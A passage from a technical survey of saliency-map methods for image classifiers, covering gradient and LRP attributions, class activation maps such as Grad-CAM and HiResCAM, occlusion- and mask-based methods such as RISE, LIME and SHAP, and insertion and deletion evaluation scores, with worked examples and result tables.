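The two networks give the same output for every input. At x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, the output is 1. LRP assigns 1.5 to x₁ and −0.5 to x₂ in the first network, but 2 and −1 in the second. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline assigns 1.5 and −0.5 in both. Sarpong and Commey nevertheless list LRP's standard rules as independent of the implementation for certain types of network.

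Much of the disagreement comes from the biases, here the two −1 terms. If each bias keeps its own share of the relevance, LRP gives 3 and −1 in both networks. In a ReLU network, this version of the basic rule gives the gradient multiplied by the input, so it has the same saturation problem. In the one-variable example at x = 2, it assigns all the relevance to the constant 1 and none to x.

DeepLIFT, a related method, handles that example in a single backward pass. It runs the image and a baseline through the network and replaces each slope with the change in output divided by the change in input. Between x = 0 and x = 2 the output rises by 1, so the ratio is ½ and the contribution is ½ × 2 = 1. But these ratios don't combine across layers as slopes do, so DeepLIFT can also give different answers for two networks that compute the same function.

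### Versions for transformers

Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients work on vision transformers unchanged, because they need only the gradient of the output. LRP needs new rules for the attention layers, where each patch of the image receives information from other patches, multiplied by attention weights. Both the information and the weights depend on the image, so a rule for fixed weights doesn't specify how to divide the credit between them.

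Sarpong and Commey, whose literature search runs to the end of 2024, name two standard methods for transformers. One extends LRP through the attention layers while keeping the total relevance constant. The other, attention rollout, uses only the attention weights. It writes each layer's weights as a matrix A, averages A with the identity matrix I to account for what each patch keeps of its own vector, and multiplies the results across all L layers:

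rollout = ∏ (A_l + I)/2, for l = 1 to L

This map traces how information could have moved between patches. The formula does not include a class logit, so the map is the same for "dog" and "sofa". Attention weights are also weak evidence about what caused an output, since different weights can lead to nearly the same prediction.

### Why maps of the same image disagree

Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Some disagreement is unavoidable because the methods measure different things. The table links each method's main weakness to the choice that causes it.

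| Method | What it measures | Backward passes | Choice behind its main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Sensitivity | 1 | It measures the slope only at the image, so it misses saturated inputs |
| Guided backpropagation | Neither sensitivity nor contribution | 1 | It discards negative values, so its maps depend little on the weights |
| SmoothGrad | Sensitivity of a smoothed network | About 50 | The noise level decides how far the smoothed network departs from the real one |
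| Integrated gradients | Contribution relative to a baseline | 20–300 | Pixels that match the baseline get zero |
| LRP | Share of the logit | 1 | Different rules divide the same logit differently |

Sarpong and Commey conclude that a disagreement between two saliency maps tells us about the network only if the same choices were made for both methods. If a dog's ear is dark in a gradient map but bright in an integrated-gradients map, the network's response to the ear may simply be saturated. Two integrated-gradients maps with different baselines can disagree without either being wrong.

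### Filters and patterns

A map can also describe the network correctly and still mislead people about where the evidence is. Take two inputs:

x₁ = signal + noise

x₂ = noise

The only linear combination that always recovers the signal is x₁ − x₂, with weights (1, −1). The gradient therefore marks x₂ as strongly as x₁, although x₂ contains no signal. For example, x₁ could be the brightness of a pixel on a dog, which depends on both the dog's coat and the lighting, and x₂ the brightness of a pixel on the wall behind it, which depends only on the lighting. A network that subtracts the wall pixel from the dog pixel recovers the colour of the coat, but its saliency map highlights both pixels equally.

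Methods that measure contribution don't solve this problem. If the signal is 2 and the noise is 5, the inputs are 7 and 5 and the output is 2. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline gives contributions of 7 and −5. These add up to the output of 2, as completeness requires, but the wall still gets a large score.

Haufe and colleagues set out this distinction in 2014 for models that decode brain recordings. The weights (1, −1) are a filter, which extracts the signal. The pattern shows where the signal appears in the inputs, and here it is (1, 0). (This is a different use of the word from a local pattern of channel responses.) For a single output y, the pattern is

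aᵢ = cov(xᵢ, y) / var(y)

In the example, y equals the signal. If signal and noise are unrelated, x₁ rises by 1 on average when the signal rises by 1, and x₂ doesn't change. In 2017, Kindermans and colleagues applied the idea to image networks with PatternNet, which estimates patterns for a network's neurons and uses them in place of the weights in the backward pass. One photograph isn't enough to estimate the patterns, because estimating covariances takes many images.

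The gradient still correctly shows that the network's output depends on the wall. If someone painted the wall black, so that x₂ = 0, the output would jump from 2 to 7. This dependence doesn't mean that the wall contains evidence of a dog.

### What a map shows about one image

In *AGOP as Explanation*, Katakam (2026) tested several methods on images where the position of the evidence was known. In the simplest tests, a small network classified images of 8 × 8 pixels by the shape of a four-pixel block. The table gives the share of images in which the highest-scoring pixel fell on the block.

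| Method | Brighter block, fixed position | Block multiplies the background | Block moves and rotates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 9% | 7% | 5% |
| Plain gradient | 67% | 30% | 77% |
| SmoothGrad | 58% | 45% | 76% |
| Integrated gradients | 70% | 10% | 97% |

Integrated gradients was nearly perfect when the block moved but close to random when the block multiplied a noisy background. Katakam attributes the failure to the gradients' dependence on the random background values, which makes them unreliable for identifying the block.

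The results were much weaker with ResNet-18, a larger network that had learned to tell whether metal or rubber objects dominated a realistic scene and was right 91.5% of the time. The overlap between the maps and the objects, measured by intersection over union, was 0.124 for the plain gradient, 0.109 for integrated gradients and 0.179 for SmoothGrad, compared with 0.130 for random scores. This doesn't prove the maps were wrong, because the target region included every object and the network may have needed only some of them.

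For ordinary photographs, nobody has even an approximate correct answer to compare a saliency map with. The textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* describes a VGG16 network that labelled an octopus on the sea floor "eel" with a probability of 70%. The plain gradient map was too noisy to interpret, but the SmoothGrad map mostly highlighted the octopus. This suggests that small changes to the octopus would affect the "eel" logit more than small changes to the sea floor. The map doesn't show whether the network mistook an arm for an eel's body or responded to the texture of the skin.

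## Class activation maps

A class activation map takes its scores from a late convolutional layer, usually the last one, instead of tracing them back to the pixels. It is much coarser than a gradient map but is less noisy and differs more clearly from one class to another.

### CAM

The original method, CAM, works on networks with a particular ending. Global average pooling reduces each channel of the last convolutional layer to a single number, its average over all positions. A linear layer then multiplies these averages by a set of weights for each class and adds them up. Leaving out the bias, the logit for class c is

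S_c = Σₖ w[k, c] × (1/N) Σₚ Aₖ(p)

where Aₖ(p) is the response of channel k at position p, N is the number of positions, and w[k, c] is the weight of channel k for class c. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, swapped the order of the two sums:

S_c = (1/N) Σₚ M_c(p), where M_c(p) = Σₖ w[k, c] Aₖ(p)

M_c is the class activation map. Here is a small example with two channels and two positions:

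| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channel A | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Channel B | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Map for "dog" (weights 2 and −1) | 7 | −3 | 2 |
| Map for "sofa" (weights 0 and 1) | 1 | 3 | 2 |

The average of each map is exactly the logit for its class, so the map divides the whole logit among the positions. Because the map adds the detectors' contributions together, it doesn't show which detectors produced the high values. In one of Zhou and colleagues' photographs of a domed building, the map for "dome" covers the round top and the map for "palace" covers the flat part below it.

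Networks such as AlexNet and VGG16 end in several fully connected layers, so Zhou and colleagues had to replace these layers and retrain the networks. This raised the classification error, with five guesses per image, from 11.4% to 12.2% for VGG16 and from 19.5% to 26.3% for AlexNet.

To draw boxes around objects, they kept the positions above 20% of the map's maximum and put a box around the largest connected region. Their best network, a modified GoogLeNet, had an error rate of 42.9%, or 37.1% with a more elaborate way of choosing boxes. Simonyan and colleagues' gradient maps, which also came from a network trained without boxes, had an error rate of 46.4%.

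### Grad-CAM

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, removed the need to rebuild the network by using gradients in place of the linear layer's weights. Their method has five steps:

1. Run the image through the network, choose a class, and compute the gradient of its logit with respect to every number in the layer's activation tensor.
2. Average the gradient over all positions of each channel. This average is the channel's weight.
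3. Multiply each activation map by its channel's weight and add the maps together.
4. Replace negative values with zero.
5. Enlarge the result to the size of the photograph.

The first four steps amount to

αₖ = (1/N) Σₚ ∂S_c/∂Aₖ(p)

L_c(p) = ReLU(Σₖ αₖ Aₖ(p))

In a network that ends in global average pooling and a linear layer, the gradient is w[k, c]/N at every position of channel k. Grad-CAM therefore gives the CAM map divided by N, with negative values set to zero, and the division makes no difference once the software has normalised the colours. Grad-CAM also works on networks where CAM does not, including those that write captions or answer questions about an image, because it needs only an output with a gradient, such as a word in a caption.

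Grad-CAM on an unmodified VGG16 located objects about as well as CAM did on the rebuilt version. Its localization error was 56.5% with one guess per image, against 57.2% for CAM, and 46.4% with five guesses, against 45.1% for CAM. The unmodified network classified images more accurately, with a one-guess classification error of 30.4% against 33.4% for the rebuilt version.

Selvaraju and colleagues set negative values to zero because they wanted to show only evidence for the class, and negative positions probably belong to other objects. Without this step, the maps sometimes covered more than the chosen object and located it less well. But the step also removes evidence against the class. In the "dog" map above, the −3 becomes 0, the same value as a position that had no effect. The map's values also no longer average to the logit.

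### The flaw of one weight per channel

Averaging the gradient treats a channel as equally important at every position. Suppose a channel has activations of (3, 3) at two positions and gradients of (2, 0). The network uses the channel only at the first position. The average gradient is 1, so Grad-CAM gives (3, 3) and marks both positions equally.

Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, skip the averaging and multiply position by position:

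H_c(p) = Σₖ ∂S_c/∂Aₖ(p) × Aₖ(p)

This gives (6, 0). Averaging can also remove a channel's evidence from the Grad-CAM map. If the gradients are (2, −2), their average is 0 and the channel contributes nothing, while HiResCAM gives (6, −6).

The flaw does not affect every network. ResNet, GoogLeNet and DenseNet end in global average pooling and one linear layer, so the gradient is the same at every position of a channel. For these networks, CAM, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM give identical maps at the last convolutional layer. They can differ at earlier layers and in networks such as VGG16, whose fully connected layers have a separate weight for each position.

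When a single fully connected layer follows the last convolutional layer, the values of a HiResCAM map add up to the logit, apart from the bias, because the gradient is that layer's weights. This proof does not apply to networks with more layers on top, such as VGG16. HiResCAM multiplies the gradient by the input, using activations as the input instead of pixels, so it can miss contributions that have saturated in the layers above.

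Draelos and Carin compared Grad-CAM and HiResCAM on photographs from PASCAL VOC, a collection with outlined objects. They used versions of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 without global average pooling, for which HiResCAM matches the network's calculation exactly and Grad-CAM does not. They also showed 250 pairs of ResNet-34 maps to online workers, with five workers answering each question. For 18 of the 20 kinds of object, more workers chose the Grad-CAM map than the HiResCAM map as better focused on the object. Grad-CAM maps also overlapped slightly more with the objects' outlines, at 31.8% against 29.1%.

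Draelos and Carin conclude that an explanation's correctness should never be measured by how much it overlaps with an object. If a network recognises trains by their tracks, a correct map highlights the tracks. An incorrect map can also make a network seem to rely on irrelevant parts of an image when it doesn't. In their examples from chest scans, HiResCAM placed the evidence for lung abnormalities in the lungs, while Grad-CAM highlighted the heart and the body wall.

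### Heat where the network is blind

Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, tested the flaw on networks that cannot use part of the image, so any heat the map shows in that part must be wrong.

The first result is a theorem about a very simple network with one convolutional layer with ReLU, max pooling and a linear layer. All its weights are random, except that the linear weights for the lower half of the grid are zero, so the lower half of the image cannot affect the logit, apart from a thin strip at the border between the halves. According to the theorem, if the network has more than 20 filters, the expected Grad-CAM value is positive wherever the image is not completely black. The guaranteed minimum has the same formula in both halves of the image, and it grows with the number of filters and the brightness of the patch.

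The theorem is a weaker criticism of Grad-CAM than it seems, because it concerns networks with random weights. In such a network, the sum of the weighted channels is as likely to be negative as positive, and its average becomes positive only because Grad-CAM sets negative values to zero. Training could in principle remove the problem, so the researchers also trained a realistic network.

They modified VGG16 by removing its last pooling layer, which left a 14 × 14 grid before the first fully connected layer. They fixed that layer's weights for the bottom nine rows of the grid at zero. The neurons in the upper five rows have large receptive fields, so they still respond to much of the lower part of the image. Only the bottom 54 of the image's 224 pixel rows, or 24% of its area, have no effect on the output.

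After training on ImageNet, the network ranked the correct class in its top five for 87.0% of images, compared with 90.4% for the same network without the blocked weights. The difference is small, probably because the objects in ImageNet photographs are usually near the centre.

The test images came from two new datasets of 100 images each, with one image for each of 100 animal classes:

- **STACK-MIX** joins two ImageNet photographs of the same kind of animal, with one filling the top 170 rows and the other the bottom 54.
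- **STACK-GEN** contains generated pictures of one animal stacked on another of the same kind, cropped so that one of them lies mostly in the unseen zone.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues measured the heat in the unseen zone by squaring the map's values there, adding them up and taking the square root of the sum. They divided the result by the same quantity for the whole map and multiplied by 100. A map with no heat in the zone scores 0, and a map with the same value everywhere scores about 49.

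| Method | Weight given to each channel | STACK-MIX | STACK-GEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Average gradient | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| Grad-CAM++ | Average of the positive gradients, rescaled using higher derivatives | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| XGrad-CAM | Average gradient, counting positions with high activations more | 23.8 | 22.8 |
| Score-CAM | Change in the logit when the activation map serves as a mask on the image | 19.9 | 18.5 |
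| Ablation-CAM | Relative drop in the logit when the channel is set to zero | 21.0 | 20.8 |
| Opti-CAM | Weights chosen to maximise the logit of the image masked by the final map | 32.7 | 32.0 |
| Eigen-CAM | Main pattern of variation in the activations, whatever the class | 51.7 | 55.8 |
| HiResCAM | A separate gradient at each position | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Every method with one weight per channel highlighted parts of the unseen zone. Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM test each channel directly instead of using gradients, but this hardly helped, because a channel that matters in the upper part of the image still adds to the map wherever it is active. The scores varied widely between images, with a standard deviation of 13.4 for Grad-CAM on STACK-MIX. An ordinary VGG16 has no blocked rows, so the error in everyday use may well be smaller.

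HiResCAM scores zero because the gradient is zero in the blocked rows. But it also leaves the bottom 61% of the image blank, although only 24% has no effect on the answer. The other 37% can change the answer through the receptive fields of the neurons above, yet HiResCAM can never mark it. All class activation maps have this limitation because they place each neuron's score at that neuron's position in the grid.

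### From a coarse grid to a photograph

The final step, enlarging the map to the size of the image, also introduces errors. ResNet's last convolutional layer has a 7 × 7 grid, so 49 numbers must cover the 50,176 pixels of a 224 × 224 image. Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues point out in *CAMERAS* that interpolation therefore produces 99.9% of the values in the heatmap.

The usual method, bilinear interpolation, blends the values of neighbouring cells in proportion to distance. Each cell of the 7 × 7 grid covers 32 × 32 pixels. If one cell has a value of 1 and all its neighbours are 0, the enlarged map peaks at the centre of that cell and fades to 0 at the centres of its neighbours, so the heat covers a square 64 pixels wide, four times the area of the cell. In the experiment with the blocked VGG16, the five rows that HiResCAM could mark correspond to 80 rows of pixels, but blending extended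 the heat to row 88.

In *On the Incongruencies of Visual Explanations and Their Robustness*, Buono, Mashhadi and colleagues (2025) distinguish two kinds of error: a map can highlight areas that held no evidence, and it can omit real evidence. In their illustration, a square, a triangle and a circle all produce the same enlarged map. This shows that a map can lose an object's shape completely, but it doesn't show how often this matters in photographs. In *Can We Use Saliency Maps for the Evaluation of Generative Image Models?*, Ristori, Bindini and colleagues (2026) tested detectors of AI-made images and found that such coarse maps highlighted similar central regions whichever generator had made the images.

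The size of the target determines how much the coarse grid matters. Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026), in *SVD-Fusion CAM*, estimate the number of cells that a target occupies as

n = ρN

where ρ is the target's share of the image and N is the number of cells in the grid. After bilinear enlargement, the highest value always lies at the centre of a cell. A target narrower than a cell can fall between two centres, and then no choice of weights can put the peak inside it. A target needs to span about two cells in each direction, or four in total, to be sure of containing a centre.

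The pituitary tumours in their brain scans covered 1.41% of the image on average, or 0.9 of a cell on an 8 × 8 grid. Grad-CAM's peak fell inside the tumour in only 1.3% of these scans, about as often as a randomly chosen point would.

Researchers made early attempts to produce finer maps. Zhou and colleagues removed some of GoogLeNet's later layers, which enlarged its grid from 7 × 7 to 14 × 14. This reduced the localisation error from 49.3% to 43.0%, although the network became slightly worse at classification. Selvaraju and colleagues created Guided Grad-CAM by multiplying the enlarged Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map. Guided Grad-CAM shows details such as a tiger cat's stripes, but those details come from guided backpropagation, whose maps barely depend on the network's weights.

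Jalwana and colleagues enlarged the photograph instead of the map. Their method runs the network on a series of copies up to about 1,000 pixels wide, which gives a finer grid of activations. It then averages the activations and gradients over the copies that keep the same label. The network produces all the added detail, but it is processing larger objects than those in the original image.

### Repairs from 2025 and 2026

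Many recent methods take detail from earlier layers. According to *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026), an earlier layer may have a 56 × 56 grid, but maps from such layers are noisy and depend less on the class. The paper's method, RefineCAM, uses the deep layers to guide the finer maps. The review *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026) describes related methods, including Poly-CAM, which combines early and late layers, and F-CAM, which trains an additional network to produce full-resolution maps.

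Other methods improve how the map is enlarged. *JAFAR* (2025) uses a trained program to enlarge the activations of a vision transformer from 14 × 14 to 224 × 224 before computing Grad-CAM. Based on a visual comparison, *JAFAR* describes its maps as sharper and more accurate than those of other enlargement methods. *Region-CAM* (2025) averages the map within superpixels, which are small groups of similar neighbouring pixels, so that the map follows visible edges. This helps outline objects, which is the paper's main purpose, but it makes the map riskier as an explanation because the edges come from the photograph and the network may not have used them.

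Two fixes concern the class weights. A softmax output depends only on the differences between logits, so adding the same number to a channel's weight for every class leaves all the probabilities unchanged, but it changes the maps. If the weight of channel B in the earlier example rises by 3 for every class, the "dog" map goes from (7, −3) to (10, 6). Position 2 now appears to support "dog", although the network's predictions are the same.

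*Beyond Softmax* (2025) adds a second output branch with a sigmoid, which scores each class separately, to recover the absolute size and sign of each channel's importance. Finer-CAM, one of the methods in the review, explains the difference between the logits of two similar classes. In the example, "dog" minus "sofa" gives (6, −6) both before and after the change. The subtraction also removes features that the two classes share, which helps when a network must distinguish similar classes, such as two kinds of bird.

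Some new methods still use a single weight per channel. *One Size Doesn't Fit All* (2026) selects channels separately for each image, but multiplies each chosen activation map by one number. It then smooths the map slightly before enlarging it.

*SVD-Fusion CAM* addresses both the weights and the resolution. It arranges the gradients in a table with a row for each position and a column for each channel. Grad-CAM replaces each column with its average, while HiResCAM keeps the whole table. SVD-Fusion CAM uses singular value decomposition to write the table as a sum of patterns, each a spatial map multiplied by a list of channel weights. It keeps the strongest one to three patterns, multiplies their sum by the activations position by position, and combines the maps from two layers.

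The researchers tested it on 859 brain scans with tumours and 1,401 PASCAL VOC photographs. In the table, lift is the share of the heat inside the target divided by the target's share of the image, so a uniform map scores 1. The peak columns give the share of images in which the highest value falls inside the target. Overlap is intersection over union. LayerCAM is an older method that multiplies activations by gradients at each position but uses only positive gradients.

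| Method | Scans: lift | Scans: peak | Photographs: lift | Photographs: peak | Photographs: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.65 | 19.9% | 1.53 | 89.0% | 0.38 |
| LayerCAM | 1.67 | 30.7% | 1.37 | 84.8% | 0.40 |
| HiResCAM | 2.02 | 25.4% | 1.63 | 91.4% | 0.35 |
| SVD-Fusion, one layer | 2.19 | 25.8% | 1.72 | 91.2% | 0.29 |
| SVD-Fusion, two layers | 2.31 | 43.3% | 1.71 | 94.7% | 0.26 |

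The second layer helped most with small targets. For pituitary tumours, it raised the share of peaks inside the tumour from 7.3% to 27.7%. But it helped only with separate weights for each position. Combining the same layers with one weight per channel lowered the overall share of peaks inside tumours from 20.5% to 18.7%.

The methods also rank differently depending on the measure. On the photographs, SVD-Fusion had the best lift but a much lower overlap than Grad-CAM, because the target boxes covered 44% of the image on average and a diffuse map fills a large box better. LayerCAM did well at placing its peak inside tumours, but its maps hardly changed when Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues replaced the classifier's weights with random numbers. The correlation between the old and new maps was 0.92, compared with 0.27 for HiResCAM.

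Better localisation did not clearly make the maps more faithful. The method finds targets better but discards most of the information about how the network responds, because the strongest pattern holds only 30–35% of the gradient's energy (the sum of its squared values). In a test that restores pixels in order of their scores and tracks the network's output, SVD-Fusion and HiResCAM were statistically indistinguishable on the photographs.

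Some of the marked tumour regions may also have been the wrong targets. Gliomas and meningiomas, two other types of brain tumour, occupied a similar number of cells, but the two-layer method's lift was 1.73 for gliomas and 4.20 for meningiomas. Gliomas have blurred edges and cause swelling around them. If the network used that swelling as evidence, a faithful map would highlight tissue outside the marked tumour and score lower.

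## Saliency maps made by hiding parts of the image

A more direct way to find out whether a region matters is to hide it, run the network again and record the drop in the score, which is usually the probability of the class. This needs only the network's outputs, so it works on any network, including one that researchers can reach only through a web service.

### Sliding a patch across the image

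The simplest version is occlusion, the method behind Zeiler and Fergus's grey square. The value of the map at position p is

A(p) = s(x) − s(x ⊙ (1 − m) + f ⊙ m)

where s is the score, x the image, f the fill, and m a mask that is 1 inside a patch centred at p and 0 elsewhere. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel. Zeiler and Fergus also recorded the most probable label at each position. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face changed the label to "tennis ball".

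The patch size limits how much detail the map can show. Any patch that touches a small detail may lower the score, so a 10-pixel eye can appear as a blob 73 pixels wide with a 64-pixel patch, or 38 pixels wide with a 29-pixel patch. But a small patch may barely change the score for a large object, because most of the object is still visible.

Smaller patches and steps also require more runs of the network. In *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, Agarwal and Nguyen (2019) moved a 29-pixel patch three pixels at a time, which takes 66 × 66 = 4,356 runs for one map. A 64-pixel patch moving eight pixels at a time takes about 441.

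### Hiding several regions at once

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, hid random combinations of regions:

1. Fill a 7 × 7 grid with random zeros and ones.
2. Enlarge the grid to the size of the image, with soft edges and a small random shift.
3. Multiply the image by this mask and record the score.
4. Repeat thousands of times and average the masks, weighted by their scores.

S(p) = Σ s(x ⊙ Mᵢ) Mᵢ(p) / (N × E[M])

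Here N is the number of masks and E[M] is the average mask value, about ½. If we ignore the masks' soft edges, a pixel's value is the average score of the images in which it stayed visible, as *Explaining by Removing* (2020) points out.

LIME, from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, divides the image into superpixels and greys out random sets of them. It then fits a linear model to the scores:

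g(z) = φ₀ + Σ φᵢzᵢ, chosen to minimise Σ π(z) [s(z) − g(z)]²

Each zᵢ is 1 if segment i is visible and 0 if it is grey. The weight π(z) is larger for images closer to the original, and the coefficient φᵢ is the score of segment i. To keep the map readable, LIME uses only a few segments, ten in the paper's photographs. LIME cannot explain a network that labels sepia photographs "retro", because the sepia tone isn't in any one segment.

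Shapley values, which Ghorbani and Zou applied to filters, also work for regions. The formula is the same, with the image's M regions in place of the filters and s(S), the score when only the regions in S are visible, in place of the network's performance. With 50 regions there are about 10¹⁵ possible sets S. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proved that LIME's linear fit produces exactly these values if an image with k visible regions has the weight

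π = (M − 1) / [C(M, k) × k × (M − k)]

Kernel SHAP estimates the fit from a sample of the sets. The weight is infinite when the whole image is visible or the whole image is hidden, so the linear model must give the same output as the network in those two cases.

### When either of two regions is enough

Suppose a photograph of a car has three regions of equal size: the front wheel, the back wheel and the road. The network's probability for "car" is 0.1 when all three are hidden. It rises by 0.7 if at least one wheel is visible and by 0.1 if the road is visible, so it is 0.9 for the full photograph.

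| Method | Front wheel | Back wheel | Road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, one region at a time | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| RISE | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.725 |
| LIME, with equal weights | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.1 |
| Shapley values | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.1 |

Occlusion marks only the road, even though the wheels matter far more. The network needs only one of the two wheels, so hiding one at a time doesn't show that they matter. The other methods sometimes hide both wheels together and so detect their effect. The road's high RISE value comes mostly from images in which a wheel was also visible, so only the differences between RISE values are informative.

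LIME's result depends on its weights. If each hidden region halves an image's weight, each wheel's score falls to 0.23, closer to the zero that occlusion gives. With equal weights, the linear model predicts an impossible probability of 1.075 for the full photograph. The Shapley values split the wheels' joint effect equally and add up to 0.8, the difference in probability between the full image and the hidden one.

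A program can also search for the best mask. Fong (2020), in *Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks*, describes two methods that learn which regions most affect the prediction when removed. Agarwal and Nguyen write the goal of one of them as

m* = arg min λ‖m‖₁ + s(x ⊙ (1 − m) + f ⊙ m)

The first term penalises the hidden area, and λ sets the size of the penalty. With a small penalty, this search would hide both wheels in the car example. A search for the smallest region that keeps the score high would show only one of them. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) makes masks of this second kind. In a photograph of ice cream, about 10% of the pixels preserved much of the network's internal description of the image. These searches usually follow gradients, so they need access to the network's internals.

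### What the methods cost

| Method | What it hides | Runs per map | What limits the detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | One square at a time | About 440 to 4,400 in the examples above | Width of the patch |
| RISE | About half the image | 4,000 for VGG16, 8,000 for ResNet-50 | Grid cells of 32 pixels |
| LIME | Random sets of segments | 1,000 in common software | Size of the segments |
| Kernel SHAP | Random sets of segments | Set by the user; 2ᴹ for exact values | Size of the segments |

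Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, timed several methods on a vision transformer that detects AI-made photographs. Occlusion took 44.9 seconds per map and RISE took 15.0, compared with 1.0 for integrated gradients and under 0.2 for Grad-CAM++.

RISE can still be worth the extra time as a check on faster methods. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) uses it as a control. If a map built from a network's internals is no more faithful than a RISE map, using the internals brought no benefit.

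### What to put in the hole

A convolutional network needs a number at every pixel, so hiding a region means filling it with something else. The filled image is often unlike anything in the training data, so the score may fall because of the fill.

In an example from Agarwal and Nguyen, a network labelled a photograph "freight car" with a probability of 0.832. A grey patch over part of the car reduced the probability to 0.391, but when LIME greyed out parts of the background and left the car visible, it fell to 0.003. A map based on these numbers would rate the background as more important than the car.

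Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, found the same problem across ImageNet. As they blacked out random 16 × 16 patches, ResNet-50 increasingly classified the images as "maze", "crossword puzzle" or "carton", which suggests it was responding to the pattern of black squares. With a quarter of the image hidden, its wrong predictions were mostly unrelated to the original label. They also made LIME maps with eight different fill colours, and ResNet-50's maps agreed with one another only slightly more than random maps would.

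A fill can also remove too little of the object. Agarwal and Nguyen hid the bird in 1,000 photographs in several ways and tested another network, Inception-v3, which had correctly identified 92.3% of the originals. It still identified 26.4% when the bird was blurred and 13.3% when it was filled with grey, partly because the outline remained visible. The figure fell to 8.9% when a generative model painted in plausible background, and to 4.4% with random noise, but noise is so unnatural that it may also have disrupted the network.

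Sarpong and Commey distinguish three ways to define an absent feature. The first replaces it with one fixed value, such as grey. The second averages over values from other images, regardless of what surrounds the hidden part. The third averages over the values that are likely given the visible part of the image. The last two agree only if the features are independent, which neighbouring pixels are not.

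Generated fills come closest to the third meaning, but they can restore the evidence that was covered. When Agarwal and Nguyen covered part of the freight car, their model filled the gap with more freight car, so the score fell less than with a grey fill. A small drop may therefore mean only that the region's content can be predicted from the rest of the image. The model also painted backgrounds poorly around a visible bird, adding stray feathers and beaks.

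Another option is to take the fill from a matching image. *Discriminative Attribution from Counterfactuals* (2021) pairs a real image with a similar one of a different class, copies the highlighted area from the first to the second, and measures how much the prediction changes relative to the size of the area copied. If a photograph has been edited with AI, the original can supply the pixels. This suits detectors of AI-made images particularly well, since a generated fill would itself be AI-made. However, most photographs have no matching image.

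Vision transformers can process an image with patches missing, so the hidden area doesn't need to be filled in. Jain and colleagues deleted the vectors of the hidden patches and ran the network on the rest. The transformer mostly kept its original label even with large parts of the image missing, and when it made mistakes, it usually chose a related class. Retraining ResNet-50 on images with half the patches blacked out also reduced the problem, but the maps then describe the retrained network. *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI* (2021) keeps the original network and adjusts the map for how unusual each masked image looks.

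### Insertion and deletion scores

Hiding pixels can also test a finished map, whichever method made it. Petsiuk and colleagues introduced two scores for this:

- **Deletion** removes pixels from the most to the least important according to the map, and plots the class probability against the share removed. A good map makes the probability fall quickly, so a smaller area under the curve is better.
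- **Insertion** starts from a heavily blurred image and restores pixels in the same order. A larger area is better.

They set deleted pixels to a constant value rather than blurring them, because a good network can often infer the content of a small blurred patch. They preferred blur for insertion, because the network may classify an oval region on a plain background as a balloon.

On ResNet-50, RISE scored 0.108 for deletion and 0.727 for insertion, against 0.123 and 0.677 for Grad-CAM and 0.142 and 0.662 for occlusion.

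The two scores can favour different maps when evidence is redundant. In the car example, the best order for deletion is both wheels and then the road, with an area of 0.53. The best order for insertion is one wheel, the road and then the other wheel, with an area of 0.73. Using that order for deletion also gives an area of 0.73, which is the worst possible deletion result.

Both scores use only the order in which a map ranks the pixels. *Metrics for saliency map evaluation of deep learning explanation methods* (2022) notes that changing a map's values without changing their order leaves the scores the same, even if the heatmap looks completely different. The fill problem also affects the scores. *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs* (2024) reports that they often rank poor maps above better ones for this reason. In one of Kuturin and colleagues' deletion tests, changing the fill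 from blur to an average colour reversed which scored better, their region-based maps or a random map.

### Searching for the best order

Recent methods search directly for an order of regions that does well on both scores. A greedy search starts with nothing selected and repeatedly adds the region that most increases

F(S) = s(only S visible) + 1 − s(S hidden)

The first term rewards regions that are sufficient for the answer, and the rest rewards regions that are necessary for it. With 100 regions, the search tests 100 candidates, then 99, and so on, for a total of 5,050. Each test needs two runs, so one map needs 10,100 runs.

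*PhaseWin* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reduced this computation by testing all the remaining regions only occasionally. After each full round, it keeps the best region, sets the weak ones aside and retests only a short list of promising ones. The table shows results for 5,000 ImageNet photographs that ResNet-101 classified correctly, each divided into 50 regions.

| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Runs per map |
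|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.465 | 0.364 | Not reported |
| Integrated gradients | 0.506 | 0.335 | Not reported |
| RISE | 0.608 | 0.243 | 5,000 |
| Greedy search | 0.793 | 0.145 | 1,744 |
| PhaseWin | 0.767 | 0.156 | 908 |

PhaseWin scored close to the greedy search with about half the runs, and both scored much better than the gradient methods. Their advantage was smaller in object detection on COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. With 50 regions, PhaseWin scored 0.479 for insertion, against 0.441 for RISE and 0.244 for Grad-CAM. RISE was slightly better at deletion, where lower scores are better, with 0.040 against PhaseWin's 0.042.

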